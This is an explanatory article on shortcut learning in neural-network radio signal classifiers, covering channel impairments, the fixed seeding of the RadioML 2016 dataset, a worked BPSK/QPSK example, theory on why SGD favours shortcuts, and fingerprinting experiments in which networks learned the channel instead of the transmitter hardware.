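# Shortcut learning from fixed channels in benchmark datasets, and how randomised impairments prevent it

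## Radio signals, channels and the classifiers trained on them

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained system learns a rule that scores well on a benchmark (a shared dataset for comparing systems) but fails when conditions change. Radio provides an unusually clear example. Every radio signal reaches its receiver through a channel, which is everything that alters the signal along the way, such as echoes, fading and delay. A classifier trained on received signals therefore learns from the signal and the channel's effects combined. If every example in the dataset has the same channel, the classifier's rules can come to depend on it. A common remedy is to randomise the distortions for each example. Understanding why this works, and what its drawbacks are, requires some radio engineering and machine learning.

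### How a radio signal carries data

A transmitter sends a sine wave, the carrier, and encodes data by changing the wave's amplitude, phase or frequency. The rule it follows is the modulation scheme. The receiver records the result as IQ samples: at each sampling instant it stores two numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), which are the amplitudes of a cosine and a sine that add up to the wave:

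$$I\cos(2\pi f t) + Q\sin(2\pi f t) = A\cos(2\pi f t - \phi), \qquad A = \sqrt{I^2+Q^2}, \quad \phi = \tan^{-1}(Q/I)$$

Here $f$ is the carrier frequency, $t$ is time, $A$ is the amplitude and $\phi$ is the phase. Engineers write each pair as one complex number, $I + jQ$, where $j$ is the square root of −1. The *IQ Sampling* chapter of PySDR, an online textbook on software radio, explains that this number's length is the wave's amplitude and its angle is the wave's phase. The carrier does not appear in the samples because the receiver first shifts the signal down to centre on 0 Hz.

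A transmitter sends a sequence of symbols, each standing for one or more bits. The simplest schemes vary only the symbol's angle. In binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four angles spaced 90 degrees apart and carries two bits per symbol. PySDR's *Digital Modulation* places the QPSK symbols at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in one passage and at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees in another. Both are QPSK, and a receiver could not tell them apart because the signal's travel time rotates the whole pattern by an unknown angle. The set of possible symbols, plotted on the complex plane, is called the scheme's constellation. BPSK's constellation has two points and QPSK's has four. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies amplitude as well as angle, and 16-QAM usually has its sixteen points on a square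 grid.

### What arrives at the receiver

A standard model of the received samples is

$$r[n] = e^{j(2\pi f_o n/f_s + \theta)} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} h[k]\, s[n-k] \; + \; w[n]$$

where

- $r[n]$ is the $n$-th received sample and $s[n]$ the $n$-th sample sent;
- $h[k]$ is a complex number giving the strength and phase of whatever arrives $k$ samples late, and $K$ is the number of delays that matter;
- $\theta$ is a constant rotation in phase;
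- $f_o$ is the frequency offset and $f_s$ the sample rate, both in hertz;
- $w[n]$ is noise.

The sum is a convolution, so each received sample is a weighted sum of the current sent sample and earlier ones. In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea and Corgan (2016) use a harsher channel model in which the oscillator and the sampling clock drift in random walks and the weights $h$ change while the signal passes through.

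The convolution alone can change the number of points in a constellation. Suppose there is one sample per symbol, with no noise, rotation or frequency offset, and a single echo arrives one symbol late, at half strength and a quarter turn out of phase, so that $h[0]=1$ and $h[1]=0.5j$. BPSK symbols are +1 and −1, so the received values are $\pm 1 \pm 0.5j$, which is four points instead of two. The same echo turns QPSK's four points into sixteen, which fall on the same evenly spaced square grid as 16-QAM.

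An impairment is any distortion, real or simulated, that the channel or the radio hardware adds. Multipath is an impairment that produces echoes, because the signal bounces off objects and reaches the receiver by several routes. Each route has its own delay, attenuation and phase shift, and the copies add together at the antenna. The delay spread is the range of delays over which the copies arrive.

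Fading is the change in that sum over time as the transmitter, the receiver or their surroundings move. Copies that reinforced one another may later cancel, and in a deep fade the signal briefly disappears. PySDR's *Multipath Fading* distinguishes flat fading, which affects all of a signal's frequencies equally, from frequency-selective fading, which severely weakens some frequencies but not others. Simulations often use the Rayleigh model when there is no strong direct path, or the Rician model when there is one.

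Carrier frequency offset (CFO) arises because the oscillators in the two radios never run at exactly the same frequency, and motion adds a Doppler shift. PySDR's *Synchronization* gives the example of an inexpensive radio with a tolerance of 25 parts per million, which allows an error of up to 60 kHz at 2.4 GHz. The offset rotates the constellation at a steady rate. At a million samples per second, an offset of 13 kHz rotates it by about 4.7 degrees per sample, or more than one and a half full turns in 128 samples. A similar mismatch between the sampling clocks, called the sample-rate offset, slightly stretches or compresses the signal in time.

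IQ imbalance comes from the hardware. A receiver obtains I and Q from two circuit branches that should be 90 degrees apart and equal in gain, and a transmitter combines I and Q through a similar pair. Small errors in angle or gain distort the constellation. Applied EE's *I/Q Signals & Quadrature*, a web tutorial, describes the result as smearing, which harms dense constellations such as 256-QAM the most.

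The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal; at 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB a hundredth. Most simulations use additive white Gaussian noise to model the receiver's thermal noise. They add an independent random value from a bell curve to every sample. Fading makes the SNR rise and fall.

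### Two tasks, with the label in different places

Modulation classification means identifying a signal's modulation scheme from a short stretch of IQ samples. It is useful in spectrum sharing, where a radio has to detect what kinds of transmitter are active nearby before it transmits. Transmitter identification, or radio fingerprinting, uses small flaws in radios' hardware to tell them apart when they send the same message.

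O'Shea and Corgan observe that every example carries information about the data bits, the modulation, the channel, and the state of the transmitting and receiving devices. For modulation classification, the label lies in the sent signal $s[n]$, in which points the scheme allows and how the signal moves between them. The other terms in the formula are irrelevant to the label. For transmitter identification, the scheme and the message can be identical across classes, and the label lies in what the transmitter's hardware did to the signal, including its share of the CFO and the IQ imbalance. A frequency offset that a modulation classifier should ignore may therefore be evidence for a fingerprinting system. The offset is hard to use as evidence, though, because it is a difference between two oscillators, and a new receiver changes it even if the transmitter stays the same.

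### The RadioML datasets

Most published work on modulation classification with neural networks has used one of two families of public data, RadioML 2016 and RadioML 2018. Tim O'Shea, then at Virginia Tech, and colleagues built both. The most used version of each has these dimensions:

| | RadioML 2016.10a | RadioML 2018.01A |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation schemes | 11 | 24 |
| IQ samples per example | 128 | 1,024 |
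| SNR levels | 20, from −20 to +18 dB | 26, from −20 to +30 dB |
| Examples per scheme and level | 1,000 | 4,096 |
| Total examples | 220,000 | 2,555,904 |

O'Shea and West (2016) made the 2016 data with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software radio, and describe the process in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. The digital modulation schemes carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bits are equally likely, and the analogue ones carry an episode of the podcast *Serial*. Each signal then passes through simulated clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise, and the examples are segments cut at random from each simulation's output. O'Shea and West scaled every example to unit energy to remove any feature that was only an artefact of the simulation. The dataset nevertheless drew criticism later for how its generator was seeded.

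For the 2018 data, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, drew a random channel independently for each synthetic example. They also recorded a separate set over the air, between two radios in a laboratory. Later users disagree about which of these the public file contains. *HFEMCNet* (2026) describes 2018.01A as combining synthetic impairments with over-the-air recordings, while *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) describes it as simulated. This disagreement makes it unclear which channels are in the training data of a classifier that uses the file.

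Both datasets are old by machine learning standards, and larger ones such as Sig53 have followed. DeepSig, the company whose team created the RadioML files, now hosts them for "historical and educational usage". It does not support them and recommends that researchers build their own datasets from real data. Researchers still used them in new papers through 2026.

### How a network learns and how a benchmark scores it

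A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, written together as $\theta_w$. It takes in the IQ samples of one example, passes them through a series of layers, and puts out a score for each class. Training needs a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. At each step the training program computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

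$$\theta_w \leftarrow \theta_w - \eta \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_w}$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. O'Shea and colleagues repeat this until the loss on a separate validation set stops falling. Nothing in the procedure specifies which property of the signal the network should use. Any property that lowers the loss will do.

The benchmark score is accuracy, the share of held-out test examples that the network labels correctly. O'Shea and Corgan's first network reached about 64.4% on an early version of the 2016 data, where guessing among 11 schemes would give 9%. Such averages combine results across SNRs, and every method does badly at very low SNR, so papers usually plot accuracy against SNR as well.

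The test examples nearly always come from a random split. *BR-FiLM* (2026) divides the 1,000 examples of each scheme and SNR level in 2016.10a into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) also takes a random sample of the 2018 data, balanced by class and SNR. Testing on held-out examples detects overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones.

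Testing on a random split does not catch dependence on anything that the training and test data have in common. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which set out shortcut learning as a general problem, researchers split data at random so that both parts come from the same distribution (i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed). The process that produced the training data, with all its peculiarities, therefore also produced the test data. For example, O'Shea and colleagues randomly split 1.44 million over-the-air recordings into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and a network trained on the larger part scored 95.6% on the rest. Every recording had crossed the same room between the same kind of radios, which stood almost next to each other. The score is good evidence of how the network performs on that link, but not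 of how it would perform on another.

### Nuisance factors, confounds and shortcuts

A nuisance factor is anything that changes the recorded data but is not what the classifier should recognise. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) gives the example of lighting in face recognition. In modulation classification, the channel is one such factor. Achille and Soatto (2017) use the term more narrowly in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They require a nuisance $n$ to be statistically independent of the label $y$, written $I(y;n)=0$, so knowing the nuisance gives no information about the label. The wider sense is more useful for comparing benchmarks, because the same factor may be independent of the label in one dataset but not in another.

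A nuisance factor that is statistically tied to the label in the data is a confound. Geirhos and colleagues recount a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The radio counterpart would be a dataset in which all the BPSK examples passed through one channel and all the QPSK examples through another. (In causal inference a confounder is strictly a common cause of two things, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for that. Machine-learning papers mostly use it in the looser way.)

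Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on i.i.d. test data but fails on data from changed conditions. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and position would each have separated the two classes, so testing on similar images could not have shown which one the network was using. When they moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

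Position was a confound in that experiment, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines every shortcut as relying on a spurious correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label. The definition of Geirhos and colleagues does not require such a correlation, and the difference matters for radio. If the half-strength echo described earlier affects every example of both classes in the same way, it is a constant, so it carries no information about the label and cannot be a confound. Yet the rule "four points means BPSK, sixteen means QPSK" still classifies every noiseless example correctly, both in training and in a random test split. Without the echo, QPSK has four points again, and the rule labels it BPSK.

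## What a classifier learns when the channel never changes

RadioML 2016 comes close to having a constant channel of this kind. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, which introduced the newer dataset Sig53, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) point out that RadioML 2016 seeds its impairments in the same way for every modulation scheme. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence, so all the signals receive the same impairments. A model may then learn the common channel and compensate for it internally instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. They give this as a reason for randomising the impairments in Sig53, but they do not measure how much harm the seeding does.

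### How RadioML 2016 seeded its channel

Identical seeding could produce either of two quite different datasets. In one, every example passes through the same constant channel. In the other, the channel varies widely over a long random sequence, which the generator replays for each modulation scheme. The second would be much less of a problem, because a rule that worked for only one channel would fail on most of the training data.

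O'Shea and West's paper on the generator does not mention seeds, but they also published the generator's code, which DeepSig links to in its description of the dataset. For each stream of samples, the code creates a new copy of GNU Radio's channel simulator with the same seed, whatever the modulation scheme or SNR. GNU Radio's documentation, *Dynamic Channel Model*, lists this number as the seed for the noise source, but the same number also seeds the fading simulation, so every stream replays the start of the same random sequence.

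The other settings determine how much the channel changes during that opening. The code sets the maximum Doppler frequency to 1 Hz. By a common rule of thumb (0.42 divided by the Doppler frequency), such a channel stays roughly the same for about 0.4 seconds. The longest streams also last 0.4 seconds (80,000 samples at 200 kHz). The simulated channel includes a direct path with four times the power of the scattered paths, which keeps the fading shallow.

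The frequency offset hardly changes either. At each sample, it changes by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz. The code allows offsets of up to 500 Hz, but by the end of the longest stream the offset's standard deviation is just $0.01\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 2.8$ Hz. An offset of 2.8 Hz rotates the constellation by only about 0.6 degrees over the 128 samples of one example.

The code repeats the same random sequence for every class, but the sequence is so short and changes so slowly that the result is close to one constant channel. It still varies slightly because the scattered paths shift a little during a stream, small frequency errors add up to a gradual rotation, and the examples come from random positions in the stream. The identical seeds would have done little harm if the sequence had run through thousands of unrelated channels, because every class would have included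 examples from all of them.

Published descriptions of the dataset tend to list its types of impairment without saying how much each one varies. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, for example, lists multipath fading, frequency offsets and timing offsets. The generator simulates all three, but readers would probably expect far more variety than the files contain.

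### Four ways to assign channels to classes

Whether a channel can mislead a classifier depends partly on its relation to the label. Mutual information measures this relation as the number of bits that knowing the channel $C$ gives about the label $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are independent. Its maximum is 1 bit for two equally common classes, and $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits for the eleven classes of RadioML 2016. A dataset's designer can assign channels in four basic ways:

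| Arrangement | Channels in the data | $I(C;Y)$ | What a network can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fixed channel | One, the same for every class | 0 | Any rule that works under that one channel |
| Class-specific fixed channel | One for each class, all different | The maximum: 1 bit for two equal classes | The channel itself, whatever the modulation |
| Matched draws | Many, with the same set for every class | 0 | Only rules that work across the set |
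| Independent draws | A new random one for each example, regardless of class | 0, apart from chance patterns in a finite dataset | Only rules that work across the distribution |

RadioML 2016 mostly uses a shared fixed channel, but it also involves matched draws to a small extent because the channel drifts slightly along the replayed sequence.

Some simulated data for transmitter identification are closer to the class-specific arrangement. GENESYS Lab's *MATLAB Simulated Datasets for Channel-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* has ten virtual radios that each send 2,042 Wi-Fi packets. The simulation passes the packets through a channel model at 16 noise levels, making 160 transmissions, and keeps one channel instance throughout each transmission. If those instances differ from radio to radio, a network can identify the radio from the channel instead of the hardware flaws. GENESYS Lab also provides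 the packets without channel effects or noise, so researchers can check how well a network identifies the radios from their hardware alone.

Mutual information picks out the class-specific arrangement as a confound, but it is zero for the other three, so it cannot show what is wrong with a shared fixed channel. The training objective can. Write $c \circ s$ for the signal $s$ after it has passed through channel $c$, and $f$ for the network. With a single channel $c_0$, training minimises

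$$\mathbb{E}_{s,y}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(c_0 \circ s),\, y\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over signals and their labels. What the network does under any other channel does not appear in this expression. Two networks that agree under $c_0$ and disagree everywhere else have exactly the same loss, so nothing in training penalises the one whose rule is valid for $c_0$ alone. If the channel varies from example to example, the average also runs over channels, and a rule that fails under many of them has a higher loss.

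### BPSK and QPSK under a fixed rotation

A small noiseless example shows both faults. The BPSK symbols are at 0 and 180 degrees and the QPSK symbols at 0, 90, 180 and 270, with one sample per symbol. The channel only rotates the constellation, by 20 degrees for both schemes, so BPSK arrives at 20 and 200 degrees, and QPSK at 20, 110, 200 and 290.

A network can separate the two with the rule "a symbol near 110 or 290 degrees means QPSK". The rule misses a QPSK example only if none of its $N$ symbols lands on either angle, which happens with probability $2^{-N}$. The examples in O'Shea and Corgan's early dataset each contain 8 to 16 symbols, so the rule would miss between 1 in 256 and 1 in 65,536 QPSK examples. With longer examples, it would almost never miss one.

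Lengthening or shortening the signal's path by a quarter of a wavelength, about 3 cm at 2.4 GHz, would be enough to change the rotation to 110 degrees. BPSK would then arrive at 110 and 290 degrees, so the rule would label every BPSK example QPSK. QPSK would still arrive at the same four angles, and the rule would still label it correctly. Accuracy would fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

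The internal compensation that worried Boegner and colleagues would give the same result here. A network could first rotate every symbol back by 20 degrees, which puts BPSK on the real axis, and then label anything off that axis QPSK. The off-axis symbols are exactly those that arrived near 110 or 290 degrees. The second step uses a real difference between the constellations, but the first always rotates by 20 degrees, so the classifier fails when that angle is wrong.

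In the class-specific arrangement, each scheme has its own rotation. If BPSK is rotated by 20 degrees and QPSK by 65, BPSK symbols arrive at 20 and 200 degrees, and QPSK symbols at 65, 155, 245 and 335. The remainder after dividing the angle by 90 is 20 for every BPSK symbol and 65 for every QPSK symbol, so a classifier can identify the scheme from one symbol without learning how many points each scheme has. If the test data swap the two rotations, a classifier using this rule scores 0%, whereas random guessing would score about 50%.

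Random rotations in training make both rules less accurate. Suppose each example has its own rotation, drawn uniformly from the full circle, and "near" means within 45 degrees. The first rule still labels QPSK examples correctly, because two of the four points always fall inside its zones (though a very short example may use neither). It labels BPSK correctly only half the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The second rule's accuracy drops to 50%, because the remainder after dividing by 90 is now equally likely to take any value for either scheme.

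A third rule works at any rotation. Let $r_k$ be the $k$-th received symbol, as a complex number of length 1, and compute the magnitude of the average squared symbol:

$$m = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k^2\right|$$

Squaring a complex number of length 1 doubles its angle. BPSK's two symbols are 180 degrees apart, so both square to the same point. The average of the squared symbols therefore has a magnitude of exactly 1, and rotating the symbols changes only its direction. QPSK's four symbols square to two opposite points, which largely cancel in the average. For $N$ symbols, the average has a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.25 for 16 symbols and 0.1 for 100.

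With long noiseless examples, the three rules score as follows:

| Rule | Same channel as in training | Changed channel | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symbol near 110 or 290 degrees means QPSK | 100% | 50% (both schemes rotated by 110 degrees) | 75% |
| Remainder after dividing the angle by 90 | 100% | 0% (rotations swapped) | 50% |
| $m$ close to 1 means BPSK | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

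The third rule works under rotation but fails on some channels. With echoes, $m$ for BPSK approaches $\left|\sum_k h[k]^2\right|$, where $h[k]$ are the channel weights. For the half-strength echo a quarter turn out of phase, this is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, which is still easy to tell from zero. At full strength, the same echo makes $m$ approach 0, and the rule fails. A large frequency offset also makes the rule fail, because it rotates the squares by different amounts before they are averaged. The offset of 13 kHz at a million samples per second would reduce $m$ for BPSK to about 0.08 over 128 symbols. Training on a dataset with random rotations but no frequency offsets would not penalise a network for this weakness.

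The example also exposes a gap in one formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about predicting how well algorithms will perform on a given problem, splits a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Let $m$ be the core part and the raw angle the spurious part. The definition fits when the example is a single symbol. A single squared symbol has magnitude 1 in both schemes, so $m$ gives no information, while the angle helps at a fixed rotation but not at an unknown one. In a long noiseless example, $m$ alone determines the label, so the angle adds nothing even in training and is not spurious by this definition. However, a network that used the angle would still fail at a different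 rotation.

### Why networks take the easier rule

A network trained on a fixed channel can still learn the good rule. At a constant rotation of 20 degrees, for example, it could learn $m$ and score as well as it would with a bad rule. Which rule it learns depends on which one training finds first, and recent theory suggests this is usually the simpler one.

A fixed rotation lets a network use a simpler rule, where simplicity roughly means lower polynomial degree. If the rotation is always 20 degrees, the squared BPSK symbols always point to 40 degrees. The network can then average the component of $r_k^2$ in that direction, which gives 1 for BPSK and about 0 for QPSK. This average is a polynomial of degree 2 in the received samples. The rule that works at every rotation needs the magnitude of the average of $r_k^2$, and even the square of that magnitude has degree 4.

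LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most detailed analysis of such a competition in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. An input in their model is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining values are random. LaBonte and Muthukumar train a two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

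The shortcut wins because it has a head start. The third value predicts the label by itself. The first and second values are each right only half the time on their own, and become useful only in combination. Let $w_{\text{sp}}$ and $w_{\text{sig}}$ be the sizes of a neuron's weights on the shortcut and on the true signal, $\eta$ the step size, and $\epsilon$ the initial size of the weights. Early in training, they change at each step by roughly

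$$\Delta w_{\text{sp}} \approx \eta\,(w_{\text{sp}} + \epsilon), \qquad \Delta w_{\text{sig}} \lesssim \eta\,w_{\text{sig}} + \frac{\eta\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Both grow exponentially, but the constant push on the signal is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The shortcut's weights soon dominate, and the network's answer on a typical example is then simply the third value.

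Once a network uses the shortcut to classify nearly every example correctly and by a wide margin, its loss on those examples is close to zero, so they provide almost no gradient for learning anything else. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the growth of the true signal slows exponentially as the average margin rises. They prove that as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the rest, even with about as much data as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

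The proof requires counterexamples to be rare, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. When LaBonte and Muthukumar made them more common in simulations, some neurons began to pick up the XOR signal after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network ended up with both. They also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the true signal eventually overtakes the shortcut after growing at the rate

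$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This value is about 0.40 when one example in ten contradicts the shortcut, 0.09 when one in a hundred does, and 0.014 when one in a thousand does. It approaches zero as counterexamples become rarer. A fixed channel is the limiting case, because the data contain no examples from any other channel.

The theorem does not directly cover the radio example. It considers a linear shortcut and a quadratic signal, while the BPSK and QPSK rules have degrees 2 and 4. No linear rule can work on average, because both constellations are symmetric about zero. Real modulation classifiers are also much deeper than the theorem's two-layer network. But the second half of the argument does not depend on the particular features. Once any rule has brought the training loss close to zero, little gradient remains for learning another.

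*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds the same order of learning, proving for a simplified model of data that networks learn spurious features faster than core features early in training. It connects this with simplicity bias, the well-documented tendency of neural networks to learn simple features over complex ones. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid that approximation because they want to describe how a network's features change during training.

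*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches a partly different conclusion. It treats training examples as players whose gradients compete to strengthen different parts of the network, and assumes that separate subnetworks specialise in separate features. In this model, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while SGD on small random batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on batches, yet it still favours the shortcut. The two results may be compatible, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires very large batches, which leave little randomness in each step. But small batches seem unlikely to stop a classifier from learning a shortcut from a fixed channel, because they change which examples the network receives together, and none of those examples contradicts the shortcut.

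### Why a random split hides both faults

A random split gives the test set the same channels as the training set, so the rule about 110 and 290 degrees is as accurate on the test signals as it was in training. With class-specific channels, a network that identifies only the channel also classifies every test signal correctly. Training and test accuracy match in both cases, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

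A larger test set does not help, because it makes the accuracy estimate more precise only for the channel in the dataset. A 20% test split of RadioML 2016.10a has 44,000 examples, so if a network scores 90% on them, the standard error is only about 0.14 percentage points.

Overlapping windows were a further weakness of O'Shea and Corgan's earlier data. Each stream's windows were 128 samples long and started 64 samples apart, so neighbouring windows shared half their samples. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of such windows to training, a test window with two neighbours has a 96% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. In that case, the network has already trained on part of the test signal, including its noise.

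Boegner and colleagues object to random splits for a different reason. RadioML comes as a single set, so the split varies between studies and the results are hard to compare. They recommend that everyone use the same fixed validation set. This would make scores comparable, but if that set came from the same generator with the same seed, a classifier that used the rule about 110 and 290 degrees would still pass. The test data need to include channels absent from training or, where each class has its own channel, break the link between class and channel.

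## Experiments in which networks recognised the channel instead of the transmitter

Researchers can test a transmitter identification network on new channels by training it on recordings from one day and testing it on recordings of the same radios from another. If all the radios send the same message, the network has to tell them apart by their hardware, the channel, or something else that differs between recordings. Hardware flaws should persist from one day to the other, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the network was using something that changed.

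In an early experiment, Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (*ORACLE*, 2018) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters along the signal, to identify 16 software radios of the same model, the USRP X310. Accuracy was 98.60% at one location but 87.13% at another, where the network confused particular pairs of radios. They estimated each radio's channel and found that the radios with the most similar channels were the most likely to be mistaken for each other. This pattern would be unexpected if the network used only hardware flaws. A trained network also gave unpredictable results on recordings from other times and places.

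### Twenty radios on different days

Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing the Fingerprint*, studied the problem on a much larger scale, with 20 software radios and more than 7 terabytes of recordings. They describe the radios as nominally identical, although thirteen were USRP N210s and seven were X310s. All had the same model of radio-frequency board. Every radio repeatedly sent the same WiFi frame to a single receiver, in ten transmissions of about 30 seconds on each recording day.

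They recorded the radios in four setups:

- **Separate antennas.** Each radio had its own antenna on the ceiling of a busy laboratory, so each had its own distance to the receiver and its own echoes. They repeated the recordings on ten days.
- **Shared antenna.** All the radios used one antenna in the same laboratory, on two days.
- **Shared cable.** One coaxial cable and attenuator connected each radio in turn to the receiver, again on two days.
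- **Anechoic chamber.** Ten radios took turns on one antenna, 12 feet from the receiver, in a room lined with foam that absorbs echoes.

For the laboratory and cable tests, they cut the recordings into slices of 288 IQ samples and took 100,000 slices from each radio, of which 70% were for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. The table shows accuracy on the test slices:

| Setup | Same day | Another day | Guessing |
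|---|---|---|---|
| Separate antennas | Near 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared antenna | 83.45% | 8.72% | 5% |
| Shared cable | 87.41% | 29.68% | 5% |
| Anechoic chamber | Similar to the cable | Similar to the cable | 10% |

These results are for equalised samples, in which the receiver has used a known sequence at the start of each WiFi frame to estimate the channel and undo most of its effect. Al-Shawabka and colleagues also tested unequalised samples. With separate antennas, equalisation made no difference, and accuracy on another day was no better than guessing with or without it.

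For equalised samples, accuracy averaged 14.5% over all 100 combinations of training day and test day. Ten same-day results of nearly 100% and ninety other results of 5% would give this average. Accuracy averaged only 5% on samples taken before the receiver had separated WiFi's many narrow frequency bands, so the network failed on those samples even when tested on its training day, although the paper describes same-day accuracy as close to 100% in all cases.

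When each radio has its own antenna, each class in the data has a nearly fixed channel of its own. Al-Shawabka and colleagues conclude that the network distinguished these radios "based on the channel only". The results fit that conclusion, but they would look the same if the network had used any other property that stayed constant for a day and then changed.

Sharing one antenna removes the differences in position, but it doesn't guarantee that every radio has the same channel. With ten transmissions each, spaced about a minute apart, 20 radios taking turns would need more than three hours. People were moving about the laboratory, so the echoes could have changed between one radio's turn and the next. Each radio could still have had its own channel on a given day, which would explain why accuracy on the second day was only slightly better than guessing.

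The cable removes the echoes. Second-day accuracy over the cable was more than three times as high as with the shared antenna, which suggests that the network relied more on the radios' hardware when there were no echoes to learn. On samples without equalisation, same-day accuracy was lower over the cable than in either laboratory setup. The radios were the same, so some of the laboratory accuracy probably came from the channel.

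The results from the anechoic chamber provide less evidence. Al-Shawabka and colleagues give no percentages for same-day and next-day accuracy there, and they say they recorded for only one day but also show results for a second. They report that training worked best in the chamber, but the task was also easier there because it involved only ten radios.

The Institute for the Wireless Internet of Things' *Datasets Release* (2020) provides the recordings from all four setups, so other researchers can repeat these tests.

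### The DARPA recordings

Al-Shawabka and colleagues also had access to a large private dataset from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its WiFi part covers 5,117 devices. Unlike the laboratory radios, these devices do not share the same circuitry. They trained a smaller CNN and a 50-layer one, ResNet-50-1D, both with and without equalisation:

| Network and samples | Same day, 100 devices | Another day, 50 devices |
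|---|---|---|
| Smaller CNN, not equalised | 31.0% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50-1D, not equalised | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Smaller CNN, equalised | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50-1D, equalised | 30.8% | 17.5% |

When tested on another day without equalisation, both networks did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 2% with 50 devices. Equalisation raised their accuracy on another day to around 20% but lowered their same-day accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. Both changes would be expected if the networks had been using the channel, because equalisation removes channel information that is useful on the same day but misleading on another.

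The second test had half as many devices, which made it easier, so the two columns are not directly comparable. This probably explains why the smaller CNN appears to do slightly better on another day after equalisation. When the predictions for all the slices in a transmission are combined into one, its accuracy does fall on another day, from 43.2% to 33.5%.

ResNet-50-1D reached 75.1% accuracy on equalised recordings from 100 devices when its training and test data both came from a mixture of days. That result is weak evidence of how well the network would perform on new channels, because the test data did not come from a separate day.

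Equalising helped with the DARPA devices but not with the separate antennas in the laboratory. Al-Shawabka and colleagues attribute this to the hardware, because their laboratory radios had the same circuitry and little else distinguished them once the channel's effects were removed, while the DARPA devices differed more.

### Simulated days

Real recordings from two days can differ in many ways at once. In *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020) avoided this by simulating the change of day. They started with clean indoor recordings of 19 commercial WiFi devices and used only the preamble, the fixed opening of each packet. A CNN trained on 200 packets per device identified the devices in new packets with 99.5% accuracy.

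They then added distortions with software. Each device had its own distortion, which was the same for all its packets within a simulated "day" and changed between days. The underlying recordings came from the same radios under the same conditions, so any extra loss of accuracy must have come from the simulated distortion.

In one experiment, the distortion was a carrier frequency offset of up to ±40 parts per million, because WiFi allows the transmitter and receiver to be off by 20 parts per million each. Training accuracy was 94.2%, but accuracy fell to 9.7% on another simulated day, compared with 5.3% for guessing. In a second experiment, each device had its own multipath channel, with seven paths of random strength and phase. Accuracy was 98% on the same day and 5.8% on another.

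The frequency experiment also suggests that the network learned the frequency offsets because they were easier to learn, even though the hardware features were a better clue. In the clean recordings, the hardware features were enough for 99.5% accuracy. With offsets added, the network scored lower even on its training data, though the offsets may also have made the hardware features harder to learn. Cekic and colleagues conclude that a network learns the easiest features that are sufficient for its task, and that offsets and echoes are much stronger than the subtle hardware flaws they wanted it to learn.

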